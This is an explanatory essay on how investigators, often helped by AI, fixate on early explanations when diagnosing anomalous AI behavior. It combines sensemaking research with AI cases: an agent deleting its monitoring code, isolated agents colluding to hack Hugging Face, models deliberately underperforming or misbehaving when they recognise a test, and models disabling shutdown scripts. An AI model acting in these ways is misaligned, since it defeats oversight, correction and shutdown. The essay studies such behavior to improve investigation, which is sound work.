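# Frame fixation in AI-assisted investigations of anomalous AI behavior

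## What the investigator faces and what frame fixation is

Frame fixation is a failure of diagnosis in which someone trying to explain a puzzling event adopts a working explanation early and keeps it after the available evidence should have led them to revise or replace it. Researchers have long described it among people working in operating rooms, cockpits and power plants. AI developers face a similar task when a model produces an anomaly, meaning behavior that its developers or users did not expect and that needs explaining. They increasingly give parts of that task to other AI systems, which can both propose the first explanation and help check it.

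Suppose a company finds that its coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software with little supervision, has deleted the code that monitors its actions. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on the research site Alignment Forum, uses this hypothetical case to show that the right fix depends on the cause. The agent may have been confused and removed the monitoring code as unnecessary while trying to make a program respond faster. In that case, a simple filter that blocks destructive commands until a user approves them should be enough. But if the agent meant to escape oversight, it will find a way around the filter, and the company needs stronger and more expensive protections. Aditya and Gerson make the same point in *Why did my model do that?*, using a nearly identical case in which an agent puts a bug in its monitoring code.

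*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) provides the usual names for the two possibilities. Misalignment is knowingly acting against the user's or developer's intent, and a mistake is causing harm without realizing it. In a mundane example of a mistake, OpenAI looked into reports in July 2026 that its model GPT-5.6 had unexpectedly deleted files. Thibault Sottiaux explained that the model had usually been trying to create a temporary directory by redefining HOME, the setting that points to a user's personal folder, and had deleted the personal folder instead (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). Sottiaux called this an honest mistake. The quoted statement gives a mechanism but no tests against other explanations, though few people would ask for them for a bug this ordinary.

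Both definitions depend on what the model knew, which nobody can observe directly. What a model knew may not even be a well-formed question, since a model can produce a judgment at one point in its text and act against it at another. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* addresses this in practice by treating a motive as a simple factor that helps explain a model's behavior across many situations. "It wanted to escape oversight" is then a claim about what the model would do in other situations, which an investigator can test.

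Either verdict can be wrong, and both errors do harm. If a company wrongly clears the agent, it installs the cheap filter and keeps running a model that can get around it and may do something worse. A company that wrongly blames the agent pays for heavy restrictions and leaves the real cause, such as an ambiguous instruction, in place to cause another accident. It also loses credibility, because people who have heard several false alarms will be slower to believe a true one.

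*If we had a misalignment warning shot* lists ten concerning behaviors for which investigators found benign explanations. The list is a good reason not to infer bad intent from a bad act alone, but it is a poor guide to how often a benign verdict is right, because it exists to illustrate benign explanations. The essay also warns that a capable misaligned model would tend to act where it has plausible deniability.

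### From alert to decision

An investigation of the deleted code would pass through six steps, though real ones double back.

The investigation begins when a monitoring system, which may itself be an AI model, flags the deletion. The flag's wording matters because "attempted sabotage" and "destructive file operation" can describe the same command but lead a reader to look for different things. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* proposes sending the most suspicious incidents to human auditors or to investigator agents, which are AI systems that plan and run their own tests on the target model (the model under investigation) and report an explanation. This follow-up takes substantial resources, so the scheme fails if the monitor raises too many false alarms.

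Next, somebody forms a first explanation, usually from the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it acts or answers. *Model Incrimination*, a study of six test environments in which models behave suspiciously, sets out a two-step protocol in which investigators get hypotheses from the chain of thought, then test them by changing the environment. The tests are needed because the written reasoning may not reflect what caused the action. An engineer can also paste the log into an AI assistant, a system people consult for summaries, hypotheses or advice, and ask what happened. The first explanation is then the assistant's, and the engineer may read it before reading the log.

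When an investigation involves too much material for people to read, they may have to rely on AI to gather evidence. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages, and hundreds of them joined in hacking Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two staff members of METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI trying to understand why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens (word fragments) long, and more than 70,000 messages and files. The investigators used agents running GPT-5.6 Sol to search this material and select a small number of passages for people to read.

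The investigators spot-checked what they could but had to defer substantially to the analysis agents. One agent missed a large amount of data while preparing an early figure, and the investigators did not notice for some time. The analysis agents also often adopted the viewpoint of whichever agent's transcript they were reading. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the models that had taken part in the attack. Even so, METR judged that nobody could have done a similar investigation in the time available without AI.

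The investigator then runs tests. The basic one is the counterfactual edit, which means changing the prompt or the environment and rerunning the model to see whether the behavior changes. For the deleted code, one edit might remove the request for speed, and another might state plainly that the monitoring code must stay. An investigator agent can run many such edits. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) introduces one such system, CHIVE, which samples a target model on many prompts, screens the responses for unexpected behavior, and investigates each case with edited prompts. These tests require recreating the incident. At a minimum, the company must have kept the transcript and a snapshot of the files, and even those may not be enough if the agent was using live outside services. METR could not run any new tests on the main model in the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI had deactivated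 it after the incident and restricted access.

The METR investigators' analysis agents wrote well over a thousand pages and often failed to highlight the most important findings. Whoever condenses material like that into the final report, whether a person or a machine, decides which rival explanations to include. Rival explanations are different accounts of an anomaly that all fit what investigators have observed so far. The summary can omit an explanation in the working notes even though no one has ruled it out.

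The last step is deciding what to do, and the people who decide have usually done none of the earlier work. Besides ignoring the incident or withdrawing the model, they can, for instance, accept a less useful model under tighter monitoring or give the safety team more staff and computing power. If they read the report through another AI-written summary, AI has been involved in all six steps.

### Frames, and when they become fixated

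A frame is the working explanation an investigator uses to decide which facts matter and what to look for next. The term comes from research on how people make sense of surprises. *Data-Frame Theory*, on Gary Klein's website, defines a frame as something that both accounts for the data and guides the search for more. An engineer who thinks the coding agent was confused will reread the task instructions for ambiguities, while a colleague who suspects subversion will check whether the agent tried to hide the deletion. Both need a frame, because nobody can search a thousand transcripts without some idea of what to look for.

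Several better-known errors overlap with fixation, and the same engineer can illustrate each of them.

- **Anchoring** is giving too much weight to an early, striking feature. She sees the word "latency" in the first lines of the log and from then on treats the whole incident as a performance problem.
- **Confirmation bias** is a lopsided search. Having decided on sabotage, she looks through the logs for "oversight" and "monitor" and never for "latency".
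- **Premature closure** is stopping too soon. The first plausible story satisfies her and she closes the case without a single test.
- **Automation bias** is accepting a machine's advice in place of one's own checking. The AI assistant's summary reads "accidental cleanup", and she signs it off without opening the transcript.

Fixation also requires contrary evidence within reach. She explicitly tells the agent to leave the monitoring code alone, and it deletes the code again. She concludes that the instruction must have been unclear, rewrites it, gets the same result, and concludes the same thing. She can fixate on the opposite frame just as well. The deletions stop once the instruction is clear, and she decides, with no other reason to think so, that the agent is obeying only because it has noticed the test.

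These errors reinforce one another. In *Immersive high fidelity simulation of critically ill patients to study cognitive errors*, a pilot study of medical diagnosis, anchoring was associated with premature closure and with delay in reaching the correct diagnosis. Premature closure can also leave a bad frame unchallenged, because an engineer who runs no tests never sees the result that should have changed her mind.

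It can be reasonable to keep an explanation when some evidence seems to contradict it. Early evidence is partial, some apparent contradictions turn out to be noise, and an investigator who changed her mind at every odd log line would never finish a test. *FOCUS* (Sieck, Klein and colleagues, 2007), a study of US Army information specialists, counts preserving a frame among six normal activities of sensemaking, alongside questioning it and comparing it with others. So a frame is fixated only if evidence that should have changed it was available at the time. This means a frame can be wrong without being fixated, if nobody had reason to doubt it, and a fixated frame can turn out to be true by luck.

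It is harder to decide whether evidence was "available" when AI does the reading. The METR investigators at first thought PHASEONE, a name that recurred in the agents' messages, was a phase of a joint project. They learned that it was an agent's name only on their third visit to OpenAI, about two weeks after the first. For most of that time they had about 285 transcripts, which by OpenAI's estimate covered roughly 30% of the relevant activity. If the evidence that PHASEONE was an agent was only in the missing transcripts, this was an ordinary error, which the investigators corrected when the data arrived. If it was in the first 285 and analysis agents had passed over it, the investigators had the evidence but hadn't seen it. It seems fair to call such evidence available if a reasonable check would have found it, judged by what people knew at the time, because clues look more obvious in hindsight.

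### How far a piece of evidence should move an investigator

We can say that evidence "should have" changed a frame only if we have some measure of how strong the evidence is. The standard measure is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Multiplying the old odds by this ratio gives the new odds.

Suppose the engineer initially thinks confusion is four times as likely as subversion, which gives subversion a 20% chance. She tells the agent plainly to leave the monitoring code alone and runs the task again. A subversive agent would delete the code anyway 60% of the time, say, and a confused one 10% of the time. If the agent deletes it, the likelihood ratio is 60/10, or 6, in favor of subversion. The odds go from 1:4 to 6:4, and the chance of subversion rises to 60%. If the agent leaves the code alone, the ratio is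 40/90, and the chance falls to 10%. A deletion therefore justifies raising the estimate above 20%, but not as far as 99%.

The numbers are invented, and real investigators seldom have good ones, but they can still use the arithmetic to see why some evidence that feels persuasive is weak. A chain of thought that mentions speed fits the confusion story, but a subversive agent might well write the same thing, so the ratio is close to 1. Three AI-written summaries of one log also don't count as three pieces of evidence. Ratios can be multiplied only when the pieces are independent under each explanation, and summaries of the same log share whatever is misleading in it.

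A badly built test also pushes the ratio toward 1, because it may give the same result whichever explanation is true. For that reason, *If we had a misalignment warning shot* advises investigators to change their minds very little when a prediction fails, unless they have strong reason to think the experiment would have worked had the hypothesis been true. This advice is sound, but it also gives a fixated investigator a reason to keep her hypothesis. She is applying it properly only if she then checks the experiment.

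### The evidence on this problem

No controlled study appears to have measured how long people keep a wrong first explanation when diagnosing a suspicious AI model with and without AI help. The concern about fixation here therefore rests on evidence from neighboring fields and a few recent investigations.

The closest experiment comes from medicine. *Diagnostic Errors Induced by a Wrong a Priori Diagnosis* reports a randomized simulator trial in which some participants started with a wrong diagnosis, much as an engineer might start with an AI assistant's wrong guess. It concludes that fixation errors may occur easily in that situation. The trial took place at a single center, without real patients, and its findings apply to investigations of AI models only by analogy. Histories of intelligence failures and software outages describe professionals working on real problems, but they have no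 comparison groups. Experiments on people who take advice from AI do have them, but they involve tasks other than investigating anomalous AI behavior.

Research on AI investigators is closer to the subject but has a different problem, which is establishing the right answer. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, avoid this problem by planting one of 14 concerning behaviors in each of 56 models, so that anyone can check an investigator's verdict. However, planted behaviors may be easier or harder to explain than those that arise on their own. CHIVE investigates behavior that nobody planted, where the true cause is usually unknown, so *Would this change your answer?* grades an explanation by how well it helps predict the model's responses to edited prompts. *Model Incrimination* also lacks ground truth about why a model acted, and accepts agreement between independent experiments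 as its standard of evidence. That standard depends on the experiments being independent, and experiments that one investigator designed under one frame may share that frame's blind spots.

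## How an early explanation forms and survives contrary evidence

People who cling to a wrong explanation usually adopted it because it fit what they knew at the time, and it then shaped what they learned next. A widely used account of this process is the data/frame theory, which the psychologist Gary Klein and colleagues developed for the US Army in the early 2000s and published as a book chapter in 2007.

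### From a few cues to a frame

According to the theory, people start trying to make sense of a situation when something surprises them. One or two striking facts serve as anchors and suggest a story that would explain them. That story becomes the frame. Sieck and colleagues put the upper limit at three or four anchors.

Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake*, which quotes the 2007 chapter at length, reproduces an example from a Marine Corps exercise. A sergeant overlooking a stretch of desert saw an enemy tank take cover and reported it. A brigadier general saw the same tank, but he knew that tanks seldom operate alone, so he checked the places from which a second tank could protect the first. The sergeant could see the same desert but had no reason to search those places. The general found a second tank, and by repeating the process he located a whole camouflaged tank company and its logistics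 post.

A wrong frame directs attention as firmly as a right one like the general's. *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills* (Phillips and Battaglia, 2003) describes a student pilot named Joe who was flying alone across Ohio to an airport about 45 minutes to the south. His frame was his planned route, and at first he *elaborated* it by matching towns and runways to his map. When one town looked too big, he supposed it had grown since the map was drawn. A runway pointed 20 or 30 degrees away from the heading on the map, and he disregarded that too.

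About half an hour into the flight, Joe began to *question* the frame because another town looked wrong and another runway was more than 45 degrees off. He checked his instruments, which showed him on course, so he *preserved* it. Then he noticed trees where the map showed flat land, which in Ohio is normally cleared for farming, but he still wasn't sure. He gave up the frame and began to *seek* another only at the Ohio River, where the bends and factory smokestacks could not be the ones he expected. He *reframed* by using the river to work out that he was 30 to 40 miles too far east. A mechanic later found that his directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees.

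Joe's instrument check could hardly reveal his error, even though it looked like good practice, because it relied on the same faulty gyroscope that had put him on the wrong course. An engineer has a similar problem if she gets her first explanation from an AI assistant and then asks the same assistant whether it is right.

The theory includes one more activity, *comparing* frames, which Joe never tried. The 2007 chapter describes a nurse looking after a premature baby whose monitors and blood pressure were normal, but who lay limp in her mother's arms, which was unlike her. Over the next few hours, the nurse weighed the same facts against two explanations, that the baby was well and that she had an infection. She gathered signs of infection while the readings stayed normal, and laboratory tests eventually confirmed it.

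Another case in the chapter is closer to an AI investigation, because the event was already over. Captain B., an Army staff officer, wanted to know why two helicopters had collided during a night exercise. He first suspected night-vision goggles, then bad weather. When he learned that the helicopters had been flying below the clouds and that the rear one was carrying a heavy load in a sling, he concluded that the rear helicopter had been unable to slow down. He still did not know why the least agile aircraft was at the back, so he kept investigating until he found out that the wind had shifted and the crews had switched to a landing approach they had never rehearsed, which put the loaded helicopter last.

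Captain B. stopped when his story accounted for everything he had heard. The theory treats this as the normal stopping point, but stopping there offers limited protection against error, because a frame also influences which facts a person looks for. He was lucky or skilled enough to be bothered by an awkward detail and pursue it.

Commoncog also takes from the chapter the claim that people find it hard to reuse a fact that anchors one frame as an anchor for another. An engineer who first took the word "latency" in the coding agent's log as a sign of honest confusion would struggle to see it later as a cover story, and vice versa.

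The theory rests mostly on interviews and reconstructions of real incidents. The early material included sessions with 12 Army information specialists and 14 stories from Klein's own research staff about getting lost while driving. These are good sources for learning what people do when facts don't fit, but they are less useful for predicting which of the six activities someone will choose. After the fact, the theory can describe Joe's decision to trust his instruments as easily as his decision to stop trusting them. Sieck and colleagues acknowledge that they still needed to specify the activities more precisely.

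### Three patterns of fixation

In 1990 Véronique De Keyser and David Woods described three ways fixated people behave. *Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) summarizes them and stresses that the first assessment is usually appropriate to the information available. Fixation often arises in "garden path" problems, in which strong early cues point to a plausible wrong answer and weaker, later cues point to the right one.

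In the pattern called "everything but that", people consider many explanations but never the correct one. An incident during heart surgery nearly fits this pattern. The team had started a drug to lower the patient's blood pressure, using a device that controlled the flow by counting drops. A closed valve blocked the line, so the device sounded its no-flow alarm. Someone opened the valve, and the drug poured through in a continuous stream. The device had no drops to count, so it gave the same alarm. The patient's blood pressure was falling by then, so the team switched the device off, but the drug kept running.

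The doctors searched for causes of the low blood pressure but passed over the device because it was off. They looked at the drug bags only when they went to replace the first one, which had nearly run out. Meanwhile, they had treated the low pressure with the right drugs, and the patient came to no lasting harm. An engineer could make the same kind of error by checking the prompt, tools and logs for faults without considering that the model might have acted deliberately, or by considering several kinds of sabotage but not a mistyped file path.

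"This and nothing else" is the more familiar pattern, in which people stick to one goal or strategy even though it gets them nowhere. Sieck and colleagues recount a 1993 experiment in which Kevin Dunbar asked participants to use a simulated laboratory to discover how genes control other genes. The participants began with a wrong hypothesis that biologists had once held, and their experiments contradicted it. None of those who kept looking for support for the hypothesis found the mechanism, while those who set out to explain the odd results tended to find it.

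People in the third pattern, "everything is O.K.", fail to react to signs that something is wrong. Joe did this during the first part of his flight. Woods and colleagues add that operators in complex systems see many false alarms and have to discount some of them, so failing to react can look sensible until a warning sign turns out to be real.

### Explaining anomalies away one at a time

Joe noticed the oversized town, but he kept his frame by finding an explanation for it. The psychologist Paul Feltovich and colleagues called this kind of explanation a knowledge shield, an argument that lets someone set aside a fact that contradicts what they believe. A knowledgeable person can produce many of these. A 1993 review by the education researchers Clark Chinn and William Brewer listed seven ways people respond to anomalous data, and only one was to change theories. The other six were to ignore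 the data, reject them, declare them outside the theory's scope, put them aside for later, reinterpret them, or make a small adjustment to the theory.

Any of these responses may be reasonable for a single anomaly, since towns do grow and maps do go out of date. The error is to deal with each anomaly separately and then forget it. Suppose Joe begins 95% sure that he is on course, so the odds that he is lost are 1:19, and each of the four early anomalies, two towns and two runways, is twice as likely if he is lost as if he is on course. One anomaly moves the odds to 2:19, or about a 10% chance that he is lost, and he can reasonably dismiss it. But four independent anomalies multiply the odds by 16, giving 16:19, or about 46%. If he explains away each one and returns to 95% every time, he never comes to doubt his position.

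An investigator can apply the lesson without numbers by considering whether an explanation's assumptions are believable together, since each might be believable separately even if the combination is not. For example, a benign account of a model's behavior may require an ambiguous instruction, a coincidental file name and a misleading log entry, all at once. A hostile account may require that the model knew about the monitoring, hid its reasoning and then left an obvious trace.

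Fixation doesn't feel like being stuck, because people are still updating their explanation. *Modeling the Dynamics of Time-pressured Diagnostic Sensemaking* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2007) discusses the American fighter pilots who shot down an American Black Hawk helicopter over Iraq in 1994, believing it was a hostile Iraqi one. The pilots had visual, auditory and tactical information that seemed to support this belief. Morrison and colleagues argue that people in such disasters keep collecting and interpreting information, but their updates drift away from reality.

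Knowledge can help people abandon a wrong explanation as well as supply excuses for keeping it. Phillips and Battaglia describe a 1984 study in which Feltovich and colleagues gave physicians cases where the textbook reading of a test result was wrong and the patient's history showed why. More experienced doctors saw what the history implied and reached the right diagnosis, while less experienced ones did not. But when Dunbar later observed working biologists, he found that the very experienced ones sometimes threw out good data that supported their own hypothesis, because they had become too ready to believe they were wrong.

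### Rudolph's operating-room study

Jenny Rudolph studied what happens when people must explain a problem and act on it at the same time. For her dissertation, *Into the big muddy and out again* (Rudolph, 2003), she observed 39 advanced anesthesia residents (doctors training in the specialty) during simulated emergencies. The residents came from several teaching hospitals, and the simulator sessions were a required part of their training.

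Each resident took over anesthesia for a simulated patient, a 29-year-old woman who urgently needed her appendix out. She was represented by a computer-controlled mannequin in a fully equipped and staffed mock operating room. Soon the resident had trouble getting air into her lungs, and her blood oxygen began to fall. An asthma attack, a collapsed lung or too little muscle-paralyzing drug could each explain this, but the simulation included evidence against all three. The cause was mucus partly blocking the breathing tube. Some air still got through, but not enough to keep her alive, and treating anything else brought no lasting improvement. Anesthesiologists learn about this problem in training.

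Rudolph tracked what the residents said about diagnoses, treatments and tests as they worked, and later reviewed the video with them. She then sorted the residents into four groups by what they had said and done. *The Dynamics of Diagnosing* (Morrison, Rudolph and Carroll, 2008) reports the results, with averages for each group in the last three columns.

| Group | Residents | Cleared the airway | Different treatment steps for a diagnosis | Times they considered their favorite diagnosis | Different diagnoses considered |
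|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stalled | 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Fixated | 11 | 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 3.8 |
| Vagabonding | 17 | 0 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 6.1 |
| Adaptive | 9 | 7 | 3.6 | 5.9 | 5.0 |

The two stalled residents could hardly form a diagnosis, so they did little and learned little. The fixated residents quickly settled on a plausible wrong diagnosis, and most of them kept repeating one treatment for it. They considered other possibilities, nearly four diagnoses on average, but kept returning to their favorite.

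The largest group, 17 residents, considered more diagnoses than anyone else but moved from one to the next without working through the treatments and tests for any of them. Without the information from those steps, they had no good way to choose among the diagnoses. Rudolph called this diagnostic vagabonding, after a similar pattern that the psychologist Dietrich Dörner had seen in people making public policy. Earlier studies had generally recommended considering more alternatives to cure fixation, but this group showed that doing so could also be a problem.

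The adaptive residents also formed plausible diagnoses, some of them wrong, but they worked through the standard sequence for a diagnosis, changing or escalating the treatment as they went. Many of these steps also test the diagnosis. For instance, if a doctor can pass something down the breathing tube, the tube isn't blocked. When a sequence didn't help, the residents ruled out that diagnosis and moved on to another. Nine of the 39 residents diagnosed the blockage correctly, and seven cleared it.

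The adaptive and vagabonding residents returned to their favorite diagnosis about equally often, and both groups considered five or six different ones. But the adaptive residents took more than twice as many steps to treat and test a diagnosis.

Rudolph sorted the residents by their behavior, so the groups' differences in behavior partly reflect how she sorted them. Clearing the airway is a more independent measure, but the causation could be reversed. A resident who happened to think of the tube early would find that the steps worked, and so would look more systematic. Rudolph also identified the four groups in the last part of the dissertation, after revising her original theory and some of her measures. The study is therefore better evidence that vagabonding exists than that thorough testing would have helped those 17 residents.

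### Why some commitment helps

To see how one process could produce such different results, Morrison and colleagues built a computer model of a doctor with a leading diagnosis. The plausibility of the diagnosis runs from 0 to 1 and starts at 0.5. Each treatment step produces new cues, which count in favor of a correct diagnosis and against a wrong one. But the more plausible the doctor finds her diagnosis, the less weight she gives to new cues, so her confidence is self-reinforcing.

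Meanwhile, an alternative diagnosis becomes more plausible as the patient fails to improve. If it overtakes the leading diagnosis, the doctor switches to it and starts a new sequence of steps. In the main simulations, the first three diagnoses are wrong, the fourth is right and all later ones are wrong.

The researchers then varied how sharply confidence reduces the doctor's attention to cues. With a strong effect, she becomes certain of the first diagnosis and never abandons it. With a moderate effect, she tests each wrong diagnosis, drops it once enough evidence has built up against it, and settles on the fourth, which is correct. With a weak effect, she is the most open-minded, but she rejects the correct diagnosis too. The cues that confirm it arrive only as fast as she completes the steps, and another diagnosis comes to seem more likely to her before enough of them have arrived.

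Speed matters too. When the researchers kept the effect weak but let the doctor complete her steps faster, she found the right answer and stayed with it.

In the model, a little bias toward the current explanation can help, because it keeps a person on one explanation long enough to test it. That doesn't establish that this happened in the operating room. The researchers built the model to reproduce Rudolph's groups, so the match isn't independent confirmation. They also note that generating new ideas more slowly would produce fixation just as well as stronger bias would.

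### The dispute over early commitment

Research on cognitive bias suggests delaying an opinion as a simple remedy for fixation. Raymond Nickerson's well-known review of confirmation bias, which Commoncog quotes, tentatively suggests that awareness of the bias might make people a little more cautious about making up their minds quickly, and calls for more research on training. The worry about forming opinions early is well founded. The 2007 chapter itself cites a study of intelligence analysts in which, when the first articles they read were misleading, the rest of their analysis often went wrong because those articles had shaped their later searches.

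Klein's group argues instead that people can't search without a frame, and that an early, specific frame helps because it creates expectations that events can violate. The nurse noticed the limpness because she knew exactly how that baby normally behaved. Experts also guard against error by building up a rival explanation, as she did, which is easier than looking for evidence against the one they hold. Phillips and Battaglia warn that training people in reasoning techniques that conflict with how they naturally decide has sometimes made their decisions worse.

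Commoncog says that advice to keep an open mind "backfires completely", because people who follow it do worse than experts who commit early. That comparison can't show whether the advice is at fault, because experts know more and might do better with either strategy. A fair test would compare people of similar skill who commit at different times.

Klein's group tested whether experience makes people less likely to settle on an explanation too soon, and Sieck and colleagues call the evidence "quite mixed". In one experiment, 60 people read about an Afghan governor whom officials had seen meeting with enemies of the United States. In the real incident behind the scenario, most American staff assumed he was hostile, while one officer thought he was naive. They eventually concluded that he was trying to build bridges between local groups. An AI model that behaves suspiciously poses a similar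 problem, because its conduct may also fit bad intent, a blunder or a purpose that observers haven't understood.

Participants with field experience considered more explanations than trainees did, 1.41 on average against 0.78. They were also more confident at the start than members of the public. Yet 59% of them said they should suspend judgment until they had more information, compared with 30% of the public. This suggests that skilled people can keep an open mind, but it is weak evidence because the two people coding the answers agreed on this item only 56% of the time. Only 17% of trainees considered that the governor might be friendly, against about half of both the experienced group and the public, and this may be because a little training had taught them what to suspect.

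A second scenario concerned Serbian students in Kosovo who stopped riding a bus to college after American forces reduced its armed escort. Experienced participants were several times more likely to ask why the students had stopped or who was really deciding. But only three participants guessed that the students' families were making the decision, and experience didn't affect who guessed it.

Rudolph's results don't fully support either position. Early commitment did not guarantee success, since the fixated residents committed early and none of them cleared the airway. But none of the 17 residents who considered the widest range of alternatives cleared it either. This counts against the idea that considering more alternatives is enough, though it is a weaker objection to Nickerson, who recommended caution but never recommended skipping tests. The residents also could not wait long, because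 the patient's oxygen was falling.

The successful residents came closest to following Klein's advice to commit to an explanation and test it hard. But Rudolph's data fit poorly with the simplest version of Klein's earlier work on decisions, in which people consider one hypothesis at a time, because more than half of her residents compared diagnoses side by side. The evidence best supports letting an investigator adopt an explanation as early as she likes, provided she gives it up because of a test result and not because she has a newer idea.

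Researchers disagree more deeply about why people fail to do this. Phillips and Battaglia say that experts reason much as novices do and succeed because they know more about their field. When they trained 10 Marine lieutenants on simulated ambushes, the lieutenants improved on situations like those they had practiced but showed no sign of a general skill at making sense of events. Rudolph reached nearly the opposite conclusion, attributing her residents' failures to weaknesses in reflection and communication rather than gaps in technical knowledge. The two findings may concern different problems, since every anesthesiologist has studied blocked breathing tubes, whereas the lieutenants were still learning about ambushes.

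Investigators of AI models can't rely much on long experience. Several information specialists in the governor experiment, including some their peers had nominated as experts, said their field was too new and complicated to have any experts. The same is probably true of explaining why a model misbehaved, especially since each new model may behave differently from the last.

These investigators have more time than an anesthesiologist and can usually rerun the event. Unlike Rudolph's residents, they also have an AI assistant that can suggest 20 explanations in a minute, while a careful set of counterfactual edits can take hours. In Morrison and colleagues' simulations, vagabonding occurs when alternatives come very quickly and tests are slow. Holding the leading explanation more firmly does little to prevent it, so the simulated doctor has to test faster.

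## Why the same model behavior fits several explanations

Fast testing helps only when rival explanations predict different results, and with AI models they often don't. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* describes this as the core difficulty in investigating models, because knowing exactly what a model did may not be enough to tell what motivated it.

People have the same trouble judging one another, but they know a lot about what humans want and fear. If a human assistant makes up the results of a web search, his manager will suspect laziness or a cover-up, and she will often be right. Those guesses may not work for a model. Anthropic once inserted fake, defamatory material about the company into the search results of its model Claude Opus 4.5, and the model reported invented results, which looked like deception. Anthropic investigated further and found that the model had interpreted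 the material as a prompt injection, an attack in which someone hides instructions in text that an AI system will read. It had been trained to ignore such attacks. Human assistants have no comparable habit, so a manager would be unlikely to think of this explanation.

The same essay describes other cases where human intuition is misleading. People who notice a camera usually behave better, but Lindner and colleagues found that Google's Gemini models sometimes recognized a test for a particular kind of misbehavior and then misbehaved on purpose. When DeepSeek R1 read a document about what would happen if it scored too well on a test, it often took the document as an instruction to do badly. One possible reason is that surprising details in a training task usually matter for solving it.

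An action may also have several causes at once. Aditya and Gerson asked another Chinese model, Kimi K2.5, to improve an email seeking investment in a company. The company's files showed that its main client used the product to track an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed the problem to investors in 65% of runs. The rate fell to 35% when the researchers removed the ethically troubling material, and it came close to zero only when they removed several possible reasons for disclosure together. Disclosure also depended on the recipient. With the same files, Kimi disclosed the problem in 88% of emails to the company's board but only 11% of emails to landlords. An investigator who reported that the model had acted on ethical grounds would be partly right, and might never look for the other causes.

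### The dispute over shutdown resistance

A long argument about one such motive began in 2025, when Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, gave models simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned them that the computer they were running on would shut down when they asked for the next problem. Some models edited or disabled the shutdown script and carried on. OpenAI's o3 did this in 79 of 100 early runs. When Palisade added an instruction to allow the shutdown, three OpenAI models still sometimes sabotaged it, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time.

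A model that disables its own off switch may be trying to survive, or it may be trying to finish its task, which it can't do once the computer is off. Palisade tried to separate these possibilities by telling the models that after a shutdown they would never run again. Resistance rose in every model it tested, which fits a survival motive. Palisade cautioned that the models had probably recognized the scenario as fiction, in which case they may have been acting out a familiar story about AI.

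Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes a similar experiment on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers counted the model as complying only if it asked for the next problem straight away, which would trigger the shutdown. They ran each version 1,000 times.

| Version of the experiment | Runs in which Gemini complied |
|---|---|
| No instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Instruction to comply with any shutdown message | 84% |
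| Instruction that shutdown takes precedence over everything else, and that the model should keep asking for problems | 100% |
| The same, plus a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

The 7% is less alarming than it looks because the strict definition of resistance includes submitting answers early or saving work. Some failures in the second version were more serious, such as attempts to rename the shutdown script or remove its permission to run. Whenever Gemini failed to comply in that version, it mentioned a need to finish the task or save its progress in its chain of thought. The clarified instructions also ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs.

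The last row is the best evidence against a strong survival drive. A model that wants to go on existing should resist shutdown even after its work is done, while a model that only wants to finish its work should resist only until then. The replacement warning is a weaker test because Gemini often suspected that the setup was artificial, and a model that doesn't believe a threat may comply regardless of what it wants. The same doubt weakens the opposite result Palisade got with its "never run again" warning.

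Google DeepMind concluded that the models had resisted because they couldn't tell which instruction took priority. It did not rule out a mild preference for survival, but argued that the wording of the prompt affected behavior too much for this experiment to reveal one. However, the successful prompt both settled which instruction took priority and told the model how to comply, because Gemini had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to accept a shutdown. The rise from 84% to 100% therefore can't show how much of the problem was confusion about priorities.

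Palisade had meanwhile tried its own clearer prompts, but they did not eliminate the behavior. One OpenAI model, codex-mini, prevented shutdown in 47% of tests despite being told to allow it even if the task was unfinished. The DeepMind researchers also ran Palisade's prompts in their own version of the experiment and found them less effective than the DeepMind prompts.

Palisade's much larger follow-up study, *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* (Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish, 2026), reports more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Even when explicitly instructed not to interfere with shutdown, some models interfered up to 97% of the time. The models were also less likely to obey the instruction when it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. This is some evidence against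 the ambiguity explanation, since moving a sentence to the system prompt doesn't make it less clear.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) reports that the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, initially resisted shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling them to comply cut this to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Telling Grok 4 to accept shutdown even if it interrupted the task only lowered its rate to 67%. The rate fell to 2% only when the prompt gave shutdown priority over "literally any other instruction". Thorstad argues that the problem lies largely with one model, and that most of the results for the other twelve could count as evidence against widespread shutdown resistance.

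BlueDot, an organization that teaches AI safety, published a small replication using Palisade's code. In about 15% of 100 runs, o4-mini resisted shutdown despite an instruction to allow it. The behavior is therefore repeatable, at least with that code, but the replication doesn't show what causes it. Google DeepMind's experiment can't establish the cause of Grok 4's behavior either, because the researchers didn't test that model.

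Palisade has since replied that it never claimed the models had a general survival motive, and it agrees that something like a drive to complete tasks explains much of the behavior. It also says that DeepMind's wording did not bring resistance to zero in every model, and that a result of zero would not have been decisive, because there are so many possible prompts that a researcher who keeps looking can find one that removes almost any behavior. For the same reason, Palisade thinks it matters how hard someone had to search to produce the behavior, and says it found shutdown resistance on roughly its second attempt.

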